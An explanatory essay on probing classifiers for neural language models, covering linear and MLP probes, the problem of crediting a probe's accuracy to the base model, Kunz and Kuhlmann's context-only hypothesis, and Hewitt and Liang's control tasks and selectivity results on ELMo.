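# Why a Probe's Success Cannot Simply Be Credited to the Model It Probes

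## What a probe is and what its accuracy was taken to show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to find out whether those activations carry some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's length. The network under study, called the base model, is trained first, and its weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. The method spread through natural language processing from about 2015, when neural networks were replacing systems that used hand-designed inputs. Researchers could see that the older systems relied on word classes and syntax trees, but they didn't know what the long lists of numbers in the newer networks represented.

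Such a network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results, called its activations, to the next layer. In a language model, each input word has its own list of activations at every layer. This list, a vector, is the word's representation at that layer.

Much of the probing literature concerns two base models from 2018. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which joins a network that predicts each word from the words before it to one that predicts each word from the words after it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) picked 15 per cent of the word pieces in a text at random, hid most of them, and trained a network to restore the originals from the context on both sides. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, and each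 of its representations consists of 768 numbers. Both models learned from plain text without grammatical labels, so it seemed worth asking whether they had picked up any grammar.

### Part-of-speech tagging as a test case

The property that probing papers return to most often is part of speech. The idea is ancient: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, trace a list of eight parts of speech to a Greek grammar of about 100 BC. The tagset in most English experiments is finer and has 45 tags. A sentence that Hockenmaier, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging*, uses for teaching looks like this once it has its tags (shortened here to its core):

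Pierre/NNP Vinken/NNP will/MD join/VB the/DT board/NN

NNP marks a proper noun, MD a modal verb, VB a verb in its base form, DT a determiner and NN a singular noun. The word "board" is a noun here but a verb in "they board the train". Linguists therefore distinguish a word type, which is an item of vocabulary, from a word token, which is one occurrence of that item in a text, and they assign tags to tokens.

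Older base models gave each word type one vector, whatever the sentence. ELMo and BERT compute a new vector for each token from the whole sentence around it. Peters and colleagues illustrate the difference with "play". Its nearest neighbours among the older vectors were mostly words about sport and games, but ELMo's vector for "play" in a sentence about Broadway was close to its vector for "play" in another sentence about actors.

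A probing experiment on part of speech then runs as follows:

1. Freeze the base model, so that nothing in the experiment can alter it.
2. Run a collection of tagged sentences through it and save the representation of every token at one chosen layer.
3. Pair each saved vector with the tag that the annotators gave to that token. The probe will receive the vector alone, without the word or the sentence.
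4. Train the probe on these pairs.
5. Test it on sentences that it did not meet in training. The share of tokens that it tags correctly is its accuracy.

Researchers usually repeat this for several layers or several base models and compare the scores.

### Linear probes and MLP probes

The simplest common design is the linear probe. For a representation *h*, it computes

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

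where *A* is a matrix with one row of weights for each tag and *b* holds one constant for each tag. Each row yields a score, a weighted sum of the activations plus the constant. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probe's answer is the tag with the highest probability. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to make the correct tags as probable as possible. With 45 tags and 768 activations, *A* has 34,560 weights.

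An MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron) puts at least one further layer in between. In the notation of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who leave out the constants for brevity, a probe with one hidden layer computes

*p* = softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*))

where *g* replaces every negative number with zero. A hidden layer of 1,000 units, a common size, brings the probe to 813,000 weights on the same input.

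A linear probe can only score a tag by taking a weighted sum of the activations. An MLP probe can first combine activations into new quantities and then take a weighted sum of those. Suppose that a property holds when exactly one of two activations is on (1, where off is 0). No linear probe can get all four cases right, because if either activation alone pushes the score over the threshold, both together push it further. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, one for the first activation minus the second and one for the second minus the first. Once *g* has set negative values to 0, the sum of the two units is 1 when the activations differ and 0 when they agree.

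Researchers disagreed early on about whether probes should be linear. Those who preferred linear probes wanted to find information that was easily accessible in the representation, while others replied that a network might well store useful properties non-linearly. Both kinds were popular, and the choice often seemed to matter little, since the two tended to rank layers and models in a similar order.

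### Early history and the thermometer

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, names two papers from 2015 as perhaps the first probing studies. One is by Gupta and colleagues. The other is Köhn's *What's in an Embedding?*, which trained linear classifiers on the vectors of single words in seven languages, among them Basque, Hungarian and Polish, to predict part of speech, gender, case, number, tense and the word's grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence. Each word had one vector regardless of context, so the classifier had to give "put" the same tense everywhere. Köhn therefore estimated a ceiling, the score from always choosing a word's most frequent class, and the better vectors came close to it. He concludes that word vectors capture a range of syntactic and morphological information. He also gives a more geometrical interpretation that is easier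 to defend, which is that if a linear classifier does well, the words of each class lie in one convex region of the space.

In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight moved from probing word vectors to probing the hidden states of a neural translation network. They predicted syntactic properties from these states to find out what kind of syntax the network had learned, and how much. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, used a probe with one hidden layer to study translation systems for Arabic, German, French, Czech and Hebrew. Tagging was more accurate from the first layer of the encoder (the part of the network that processes the source sentence) than from the second, although two-layer systems translated better than one-layer systems. They suggested that lower layers represent the structure of words and higher layers represent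 more of the meaning. It became common to report which layer gave the best probe score for a property, and to conjecture from this what each layer does.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear probes to many layers of image-recognition networks and trained each probe to predict the same categories as the network itself. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once, and the comparison stuck. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error fell at almost every block, from 94 per cent at the first of sixteen to 31 per cent at the last. Alain and Bengio also built an excessively deep network, with 128 layers, and added a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped half.

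Comparing a probe to a thermometer is reassuring, because a thermometer's reading is a fact about the room and taking it doesn't change the room. Alain and Bengio made sure that training a probe could not change the base model. They also liked linear probes because the training problem has no suboptimal local minima, so two people who probe the same layer with the same data should get essentially the same result. Probing was also fast. Once they had saved ResNet-50's activations to disk, they could process about 6,000 training examples a second, compared with about 100 when they had to run the network each time.

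The method could also reveal things that nobody expected. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, probed vectors that represented whole sentences, including some that were just the average of a sentence's word vectors. A probe could sort these averages into eight bands of sentence length with an accuracy of 45 to 65 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for always guessing the most common band, even though averaging should discard the number of words. The probe had led the researchers to a real property of the representation. Word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel when averaged, so longer sentences tend to have shorter average vectors.

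### From accuracy to learning

The early papers took high accuracy to mean that the network had learned the property, and low accuracy to mean that it had not. Belinkov and colleagues used the quality of the classifier as a proxy for the quality of the representations, and so as a measure of how well the translation system had learned the relevant features. Adi and colleagues stated that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the representation, then the representation does not encode it, though they added that this might only mean the property is "not encoded in a useful way".

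Peters and colleagues trained a linear probe to tag parts of speech from ELMo's representations. It reached 97.3 per cent accuracy from the first layer and 96.8 per cent from the second, while purpose-built taggers of the time scored between 97.3 and 97.8. Because a linear classifier adds little capacity, they called the experiment a direct test of ELMo's representations and took the result as evidence that the first layer represents syntax better than the second.

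The wording varied a good deal from paper to paper. Belinkov collects examples in which good probing performance shows the "quality" of a representation, or that information in it is "readable" or "extractable", often without a definition of any of these. Some researchers went further and read a linear probe's success as a sign of which features the network itself employs. At least three different claims are mixed up here:

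- **Present:** the representation contains information about the property, in the sense that knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the property, however hard it may be to get the answer out.
- **Extractable:** a probe of a stated kind, after training on labelled examples, can predict the property from the representations of new inputs.
- **Used:** the base model relies on the information in its own computation, so that its behaviour would change if the information were gone.

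Alain and Bengio already saw the gap between the first two. A later layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the image's category than that layer did. Probes on deeper layers still did better, because the information had become easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same picture as a page of raw computer code. Both contain the lion, but a person on the savannah could recognize it in time only from the photograph.

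A linear probe can also fail to extract information that is present in a network's activations and used by the network. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) describes a small network trained to do division in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), with an MLP as its final stage in place of the usual linear one. The network got about 95 per cent of new problems right. In training runs where it had not settled on one particular circular arrangement of the numbers, a linear probe on the activations that the MLP reads got only about 20 per cent right.

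A probing experiment directly tests the second claim. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, which accompanied Hewitt and Liang's paper, describes how the method replaces one hypothesis with another. Researchers begin with the idea that a network has developed a notion of, say, part of speech, and encodes it because this helps with predicting words. That is hard to test, so they test whether a given family of classifiers, trained in a given way on a given dataset, can predict part of speech on new examples, and do so better from the network's representations than from some simpler representation. Even if they can, it remains open how much of the success is due to what the probe itself learned from its labels. Belinkov observes that early work largely took for granted that the base model uses the property.

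### Probes on large language models

The base models have grown enormously since ELMo, but the probes have changed little. Researchers now train linear probes on the hidden states of large language models such as LLaMA and Mistral, for properties that range from the emotion in a sentence to whether a statement is true or an answer deceptive. They also use a trained probe's weights as a direction in the space of activations, and pushing the activations along that direction can change what the model writes. Much recent work has focused on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn without labels to break activations down into many candidate features, but according to the evaluations that Saurez and colleagues cite, these do not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks. Saurez and colleagues think linear probes do so well for a structural reason. The parts of a transformer,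 the design behind BERT and nearly all of its successors, pass information to one another largely through linear maps, so a feature that one part is to read from another must be in a form that a linear map can extract.

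## Why a high score is a joint product of probe, labels and model

A thermometer works without anyone first showing it thousands of correct temperatures. A probe starts with arbitrary weights and becomes accurate only by training on correct answers to the very question that the researcher is asking about the base model. For their part-of-speech probes, Hewitt and Liang used nearly 40,000 sentences of such answers. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from the answers and not from anything the base model worked out. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) both call this an attribution problem. The argument behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

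1. Training gives the probe labelled answers to the question under study.
2. Representations keep most of the information in the input.
3. A flexible enough learner with enough data can learn any task from inputs that keep the information the task needs.
4. So the probe would score well whether or not the base model had worked out the property.

Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares the probed model to a camera. We can train a neural network to recognize objects in a camera's photographs, but that doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognize them. The network learned to do so, using information in the photographs.

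A high score can be weak evidence that the base model worked out the property. Suppose that a probe would score well 99 per cent of the time if the model had worked it out, and 90 per cent of the time if it had not. By Bayes' rule, a high score then multiplies the odds that the model worked it out by 99/90, or 1.1, which should barely raise anyone's confidence that it did. The model may still have learned the property perfectly.

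### How well the premises hold

Ordinary probes train on labels, so avoiding the first premise requires a different method. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) reads representations along fixed, untrained directions. *Probing the Latent World* uses a component that learns to sort activations into discrete symbols without task labels. Both methods avoid training on labels, but they also lose some of what made probing attractive. A researcher studying part of speech, for example, still needs part-of-speech tags at some point, if only to check what the symbols correspond to.

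The second premise, that representations keep most of the input, gained strong support from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). In it, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that two different texts almost surely produce different last-token vectors in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models. The proof relies on the activations being an analytic (very smooth) function of the network's weights. For any two texts, this means that the weights that give them the same vector fill either the whole space of possible weights or a set of zero volume. One choice of weights that separates the texts is enough to rule out the whole space. Random starting weights fall outside a set of zero volume with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. They also compared about five billion pairs of real texts and found no two with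 the same vector.

Although the vectors differ, a probe may not be able to tell what the difference stands for. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were only 0.001 apart. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered whole texts exactly, including 100 texts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, but their procedure runs the base model on candidate tokens until the vectors match, and it needs the vectors from every position. They left recovery from a single vector, which is all that many probes receive, to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise reports that only one text fits a given set of hidden states, but that computing it efficiently is difficult.

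Results for single vectors are more mixed. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder that receives only the last token's vector. It recovered roughly half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages and a smaller share in longer ones, though it still tended to recover the topic. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from vectors in two Llama models. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the current token. Different texts still give different vectors, so the information is presumably still there, but a linear probe can no longer recover it. *Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) also found the exact identity of a neighbouring word hard to recover, and suggests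 that the vectors encode the word's relevant features more strongly than its identity.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, particularly the words "flexible enough" and "enough data". With unlimited flexibility and data, the premise is hard to dispute. But a well-encrypted sentence keeps all of its information too, and no probe of ordinary size would learn to tag words from it. Real probes are small and train on limited data, and many researchers conclude from this that a simple probe cannot learn the task for itself. In November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* still justified its linear probes as simple enough to read what a state encodes "rather than learn the task themselves", citing Hewitt and Liang.

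Nobody has shown how limited a probe must be before it cannot learn a task itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, looked in learning theory for a proof that a given probe with a given amount of data is too weak to learn a given task. They found only rules of thumb for choosing a dataset size. Linear probes can learn quite a lot, as a very small example shows.

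### Four words and a lookup table

Suppose a language has four words, and a base model gives each word a vector at right angles to the others. After training, someone tosses a coin for each word to label it X or Y.

| Word | Vector | Label |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 0, 0, 0) | X |
| river | (0, 1, 0, 0) | Y |
| stone | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Y |
| cloud | (0, 0, 0, 1) | X |

A linear probe with the weights (1, −1, −1, 1) gives "lamp" and "cloud" a score of 1 and the other two words a score of −1. If it answers X whenever the score is positive, it is always right. Each word has its own weight, so training simply stores each word's answer in that weight.

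The probe also labels every word correctly in sentences outside its training data, such as "cloud river lamp", because each word appeared in that data. Researchers normally test on held-out data to catch a classifier that has only memorized its training examples. Here the probe scores 100 per cent on held-out sentences, even though the base model could not have learned the property, which did not exist until someone tossed the coins.

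The vectors need not be at right angles, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A space of 768 dimensions has room for 768 such vectors, so a linear probe on BERT-sized representations could hold arbitrary labels for several hundred words. Real vocabularies are much larger, and BERT's vector for a word changes with the sentence, so the lookup table would be imperfect. But a few hundred common words make up more than half of ordinary English text. Testing only on words absent from the training set would keep memorized labels from raising the score. Hewitt and Liang instead measured memorization directly with control tasks, which give real words random labels.

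In practice, a probe may memorize only part of the answer and read the rest from the representations. Hewitt's blog post describes a toy language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a base model whose representations distinguish Q from the other two but don't distinguish R from S. If the representations also identify each word, as real ones usually do, the probe can memorize which words are R and which are S. It then distinguishes all three parts of speech, even though the base model only separated Q from the rest.

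### A feature that the probe computes

A probe can also produce a property by combining things that the representation does contain. In the earlier example of two activations, *a* and *b*, that are each either on or off, the label is "*a* or *b* but not both" (exclusive or, or XOR). A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by answering yes whenever *a* or *b* is on, while a small MLP probe gets all four.

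The base model stored *a* and *b* but did not compare them. The probe's hidden layer compares them, and the probe learned to do this from the XOR labels. A researcher who cited the MLP's perfect score as evidence that the representation "encodes XOR" would be crediting the base model with the probe's calculation.

Hewitt and Liang suspect that something like this happened in their part-of-speech experiments. In the company name "Cara Operations Co.", the correct tag for "Operations" is NNP, a singular proper noun. MLP probes often tagged words like this as NNPS, a plural proper noun, and linear probes did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP combines separate signs that the word is plural and that it is a proper noun. This is a conjecture based on inspecting the errors by hand, but it would explain why the more powerful probe made this mistake more often.

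Even when a linear probe succeeds at XOR, it is uncertain whether the base model computed XOR. The blog post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B that detected the XOR of pairs of features with no apparent use to the model. One commenter reported trying something similar on another model and never getting above 75 per cent, the score that "or" alone achieves. Another suggested that a network may compute *a* slightly differently when *b* is on, because the two calculations share some parts. A linear probe could detect this interference in a space with thousands of dimensions, even if XOR plays no role in what the network does.

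### A correlate of the label

A probe that memorizes or combines recovers the property that the labels describe. A probe can also score well by finding something else that tends to accompany the label in the dataset. The choice of examples matters most in this case, because a different sample of labelled sentences could lead to a different result even with the same base model and the same kind of probe.

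*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested probes that had learned to find the grammatical links between words. At test time, the researchers replaced words with made-up ones, as in the poem "Jabberwocky", but kept each sentence's structure the same. The share of links found by a perceptron probe fell by 15.4 percentage points on average across BERT and two related models. So the probes had been relying partly on what words mean, such as which things usually act on which others. Made-up words may also disrupt the base model itself, which would account for some of the drop. The probes still beat the simple baselines, in BERT's case by about 20 points, so they were not relying on meaning alone.

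Truth is a harder case because so many other features correlate with it. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes for true and false statements did badly on negated statements, even after training on both the same statements without the negation and other negated examples. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not much beyond them. The paper accepts that this is a legitimate concern, but replies that if a probe succeeds, the representation must at least carry information that correlates with truth. That is correct as a claim about what information is present in the representation.

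A correlate can also make the base model look worse than it is, so a low score is as much a joint product as a high one. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) points out that a probe may fail on a new dataset because it learned a quirk of the old one, even though the base model represents the behaviour well.

### What a word's vector reveals about its neighbours

Many researchers thought they could keep the probe from learning the task by showing it only one word's vector at a time. A part of speech or a grammatical role depends on the rest of the sentence. They reasoned that a probe that is never given the other words cannot compute how they relate to this one, so the base model must already have done so.

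Kunz and Kuhlmann tested how much a single vector reveals about the words around it. They took vectors from BERT and ELMo and trained a separate probe for each position from three words before to three words after. Each probe had one hidden layer of 64 units and 43,124 training examples, and it had to name the word at its position out of 8,282 possibilities. The results, as percentages of words that the probe named correctly, were as follows:

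| Word to name | ELMo, plain word vectors | ELMo, layer 1 | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word itself | 85.0 | 81.5 | 84.8 |
| previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

An accuracy of 62 per cent is remarkably high with more than 8,000 possible answers. Kunz and Kuhlmann regard these figures as conservative. They count a probe as wrong when it names the wrong form of the right word, although that form would be nearly as useful for most grammatical purposes.

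A probe could learn grammar from vectors that record only a word and its neighbours. If the vector for "board" records whether the previous word was "the" or "they", the probe can learn from the tags that "board" is a noun after "the" and a verb after "they". The base model would not need to represent the category of noun. It would only need to record the neighbouring words, which is useful for a network trained to restore missing words.

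Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They propose that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in a representation should first be able to reject this hypothesis, and they argue that earlier studies could not. For example, a probe scoring higher on the representation than on plain word vectors is not enough to reject it, because plain word vectors carry little information about a word's neighbours.

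The hypothesis also suggests another explanation for the popular finding that a network's lower layers handle parts of speech and its middle layers handle syntax. The previous word was easiest to recover from BERT's vectors at layer 2, the next word at layer 3, and words two steps away at layer 6. Part-of-speech tagging depends mostly on the word and its immediate neighbours, while syntax depends on a wider stretch of the sentence. The probe for each task may therefore do best at the layer whose vectors best preserve the words that task depends on.

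They then weakened the probe by cutting its hidden units from 64 to 1 or its training examples from 4,096 to 64. The tasks were to name the grammatical link between two words and to decide whether one word was the head of the other. If layer 6 of BERT contained ready-made syntax, its advantage over BERT's plain word vectors should be greatest when the probe has little chance to learn. But the probe did better on the plain vectors with up to 1,024 examples for naming links and up to 512 for finding heads, and did better on layer 6 only with more examples. This does not prove that layer 6 lacks syntax, because the simplest clues, such as the word "the", are probably clearer in the plain vectors, but it undermines the idea that a weak probe can only read what is already there.

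Kunz and Kuhlmann claim that probes might rely on neighbouring words alone, and that accuracy by itself cannot rule this out. Their argument does not show that probes do this, and there is some evidence against it. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) found that local context did not fully explain ELMo's results on a range of probing tasks.

### How much credit the base model deserves

Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their materials and their skill. A probe's materials are the model's representations, and its skill is its expressivity. A high score is therefore some evidence that the representations are good, but a sufficiently expressive probe can do well even with poor ones.

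A natural reply is that the base model must deserve some of the credit, because the probe has only the model's activations to work with. Tenney, Das and Pavlick rely on a version of this argument in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). Their probe receives only the vectors of the words in question, so they write that it "must rely on the encoder" for information about how those words relate to each other and to the sentence.

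The reply is right as far as it goes. If a probe tags new sentences well, the representation must contain information about the tags. And if the probe sees only the vector for "board", anything it can tell about the previous word got there through the base model. But getting it there may have involved no more than copying. The annotators chose their tags by reading the sentence, so the sentence already contains nearly everything that determines the tags, and any network that preserves the sentence preserves that information as well. As *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the literature, an expressive enough probe will recover any property that is computable from the input, so accuracy means little without something to compare it with. (Even an untrained network passes on a good deal of its input.)

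The score also can't be divided into separate shares for the base model and the probe, because the contribution of each depends on the other. In the XOR example, suppose that the four cases are equally common and that the activations carry no information about *a* or *b*. Any probe then gets 50 per cent at best. With *a* and *b* available, a linear probe gets 75 per cent and an MLP gets 100. The same base model therefore contributes 25 points if the probe is linear and 50 if it is an MLP. Similarly, the MLP's hidden layer adds 25 points if *a* and *b* are available, but nothing otherwise.

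The problem is most acute when the probe is itself a large language model. Some researchers now feed one model's activations into a second model, which answers questions about them in plain English. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual questions, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. A version of Llama trained to read activations got 64 per cent right on average, and so did the same model without that training when it was given only the original text. In another test, they reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from the reconstruction, which on most tasks worked about as well as reading the activations directly. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), who train such readers, call this text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They now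 try to choose training questions that are hard to answer from the nearby text.

Li and colleagues also trained the reader model on facts about invented people that the model under study had never encountered. Given that model's activations, the reader named the right favourite food 45 per cent of the time. There were at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains some of this but hardly all of it. The reader identified the person from the activations and supplied the food from its own training.

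Sometimes the information is in the activations and the base model still can't do the task. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on networks at successive stages of training. In all eight tasks, the probes could extract the correct answer at stages when the network could not yet produce it. The paper concludes only that the information was present, and notes that the probe is a trained classifier with its own capacity to learn the mapping.

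## Control tasks: testing what the probe can learn by itself

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, we can train it on something the base model cannot have learned. Hewitt and Liang made up part-of-speech tags at random and trained the usual probes to predict them. Their base model, ELMo, had finished training before they drew the tags. They call this a control task, and compare the probe's accuracy on it with its accuracy on the real tags.

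### Random tags that stay with the word

For part of speech, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, independently of all the others.
2. Give every token the tag of its type, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a fresh probe of the same design on these tags, with the same representations and settings as before.
4. Test it on held-out sentences, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on real tags.

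The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the probing task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose that the draw gives DT to "join", NNP to "the", MD to "board" and VB to "train". Two short phrases then have these tags:

| Phrase | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| join the board | VB DT NN | DT NNP MD |
| board the train | VB DT NN | MD NNP VB |

The real tags are the same in both phrases, because each is a verb followed by a determiner and a noun. The control tags depend only on the word, so "board" is MD both times. Grammatical information doesn't help predict the control tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and output the tag it memorized for that word in training.

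Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have both structure and randomness. Structure means that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. If each token got a fresh random label instead, nothing the probe learned in training would apply to a new sentence. Randomness means that one word's label can't be predicted from another's. Otherwise, the labels might follow a pattern the base model had already learned, such as a shared tag for all words ending in "-ing", and the task would no longer isolate what the probe learned.

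They drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in real text, so that guessing common tags is about equally accurate on both tasks. The best possible score on the control task is the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in training, plus some correct guesses on the rest.

Their second task was to find each word's parent, the word it grammatically depends on. The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences vary in length, so the control task could not assign each word a fixed random position. Instead they gave each word type one of three rules at random: pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The probe takes the vectors of the whole sentence as input and scores each word as a possible parent. The simplest probe for this is bilinear, which means the score is a weighted sum of products of the two words' activations.

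### What probes on ELMo could memorize

With default settings, probes on ELMo's first layer gave these percentages:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parent word | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
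| Parent word | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The text of the paper gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table lists that figure for a version with an extra constraint.)

On real tags, the MLP part-of-speech probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the other probe, but on made-up tags it is 21.6 points more accurate. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on real tags may come from the probe's own expressivity.

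Even the linear probe, which was supposed to be too simple to learn a task, learned arbitrary tags well enough to label 71.2 per cent of tokens in new sentences correctly.

Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's accuracy is due to the base model. A probe that can memorize 92.8 per cent of random tags did not necessarily memorize the real ones, since real tags follow patterns that the representation may make easy to find. In the parent-word task, the parent of "the" is in a different place in almost every sentence, so a probe could not score 92.3 per cent by memorizing a list of words and positions. The MLP must have learned something more general, despite its negative selectivity. But a probe that can learn a separate rule for each of thousands of words could plausibly also learn some rules of grammar from its labels.

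### Making a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of constraining their probes. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best for part-of-speech MLPs. Part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 97.2 per cent, while accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8 to 80.6, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. They concluded that the usual MLP probes, with hundreds of hidden units, were much larger than necessary. A similar limit on the linear probe raised its selectivity to 33.0.

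Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better on the parent-word task. It raised the selectivity of the MLP with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, but lowered its accuracy by almost two points. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 helped with part of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. On the parent-word task, less data made the probe much less accurate.

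Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time. It slightly lowered selectivity for part-of-speech MLPs, from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two, but helped the linear probe (29.8) and the bilinear probe (16.7). Stopping training early made little difference to part-of-speech probes.

Researchers normally use such methods to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap is a poor guide to this kind of memorization, because memorized tags work equally well in new sentences, as they did in the four-word example.

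No method worked across a wide range of settings, and Hewitt and Liang had to choose the best settings by hand. (Codelength, a later measure that counts both the effort and the success of extraction, depends less on such choices.) They found that linear and bilinear probes were the most selective and needed little tuning. But a tuned MLP with two hidden layers found 92.8 per cent of parents, compared with 91.0 per cent for the tuned bilinear probe, so a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. They accept that this sometimes makes an MLP the better choice.

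Researchers have not agreed on how selective a probe must be. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, used an MLP probe on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The probe got 96 per cent of real tags and 63 per cent of control tags right, a selectivity of 33 points, which they considered in line with probes that others had accepted. But they used 17 tags instead of 45, and they stopped training on the control task after as many steps as the real task had taken. If arbitrary tags take longer to learn, stopping then would have lowered the control score. It is therefore hard to say whether their MLP was more selective than Hewitt and Liang's linear probe.

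### A different ranking of ELMo's layers

Hewitt and Liang then trained the same linear probe on representations from each of ELMo's two layers and from an untrained network that took ELMo's plain word vectors as input. The control scores here are calculated from the other two columns.

| Representation | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
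| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Judged by accuracy, ELMo's first layer is best for predicting parts of speech, as Peters and colleagues had concluded. The second layer barely beats a network that has learned nothing about context, and with an MLP probe it scores slightly lower (97.0 against 97.1). These accuracies could be taken to mean that the second layer adds no information about parts of speech.

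The control scores suggest another explanation for the first layer's small lead. It may come from word identity, which is a very good clue to a word's tag and is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the plain word vectors. The second layer gives the probe less help in identifying words, yet the probe tags almost as accurately from it, so it must rely more on something else, which Hewitt and Liang think emerged in ELMo's training.

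That seems likely, though it isn't the only possibility. A probe that gets 65 per cent of random tags right can still identify many words, and it could also be using the identity of neighbouring words, as Kunz and Kuhlmann later argued. The second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher because its control accuracy is 6 points lower, even though it does slightly worse on the real task. This is a good reason to doubt that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but a weaker reason to believe that the second does.

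The pattern is also less consistent than the paper states. Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer was more selective with every probe on both tasks. But in their table, the bilinear probe for parents has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. It is also more accurate on the first layer, at 89.7 per cent compared with 84.5 per cent on the second.

### Whether memorization is a fault

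Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs controls but object to these ones. They also argue more broadly, using mutual information, that learning a task and reading it from the representation are the same thing. Their objection to control tasks is that they remove ambiguity. They point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it must always have the same tag. The best model for such a task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new.

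Hewitt and Liang could accept this, since the ceiling they give for the control task is essentially the score of this table, and the task is meant to show how closely a probe can imitate a lookup table. The point about ambiguity is a bigger problem for selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Ambiguous words make the real task harder than the control task, and regularities among words make it easier, so the two accuracies are on somewhat different scales and a selectivity of zero does not mark any particular boundary.

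Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalize a probe for memorizing. Speakers of a language have to memorize thousands of words, and choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing.

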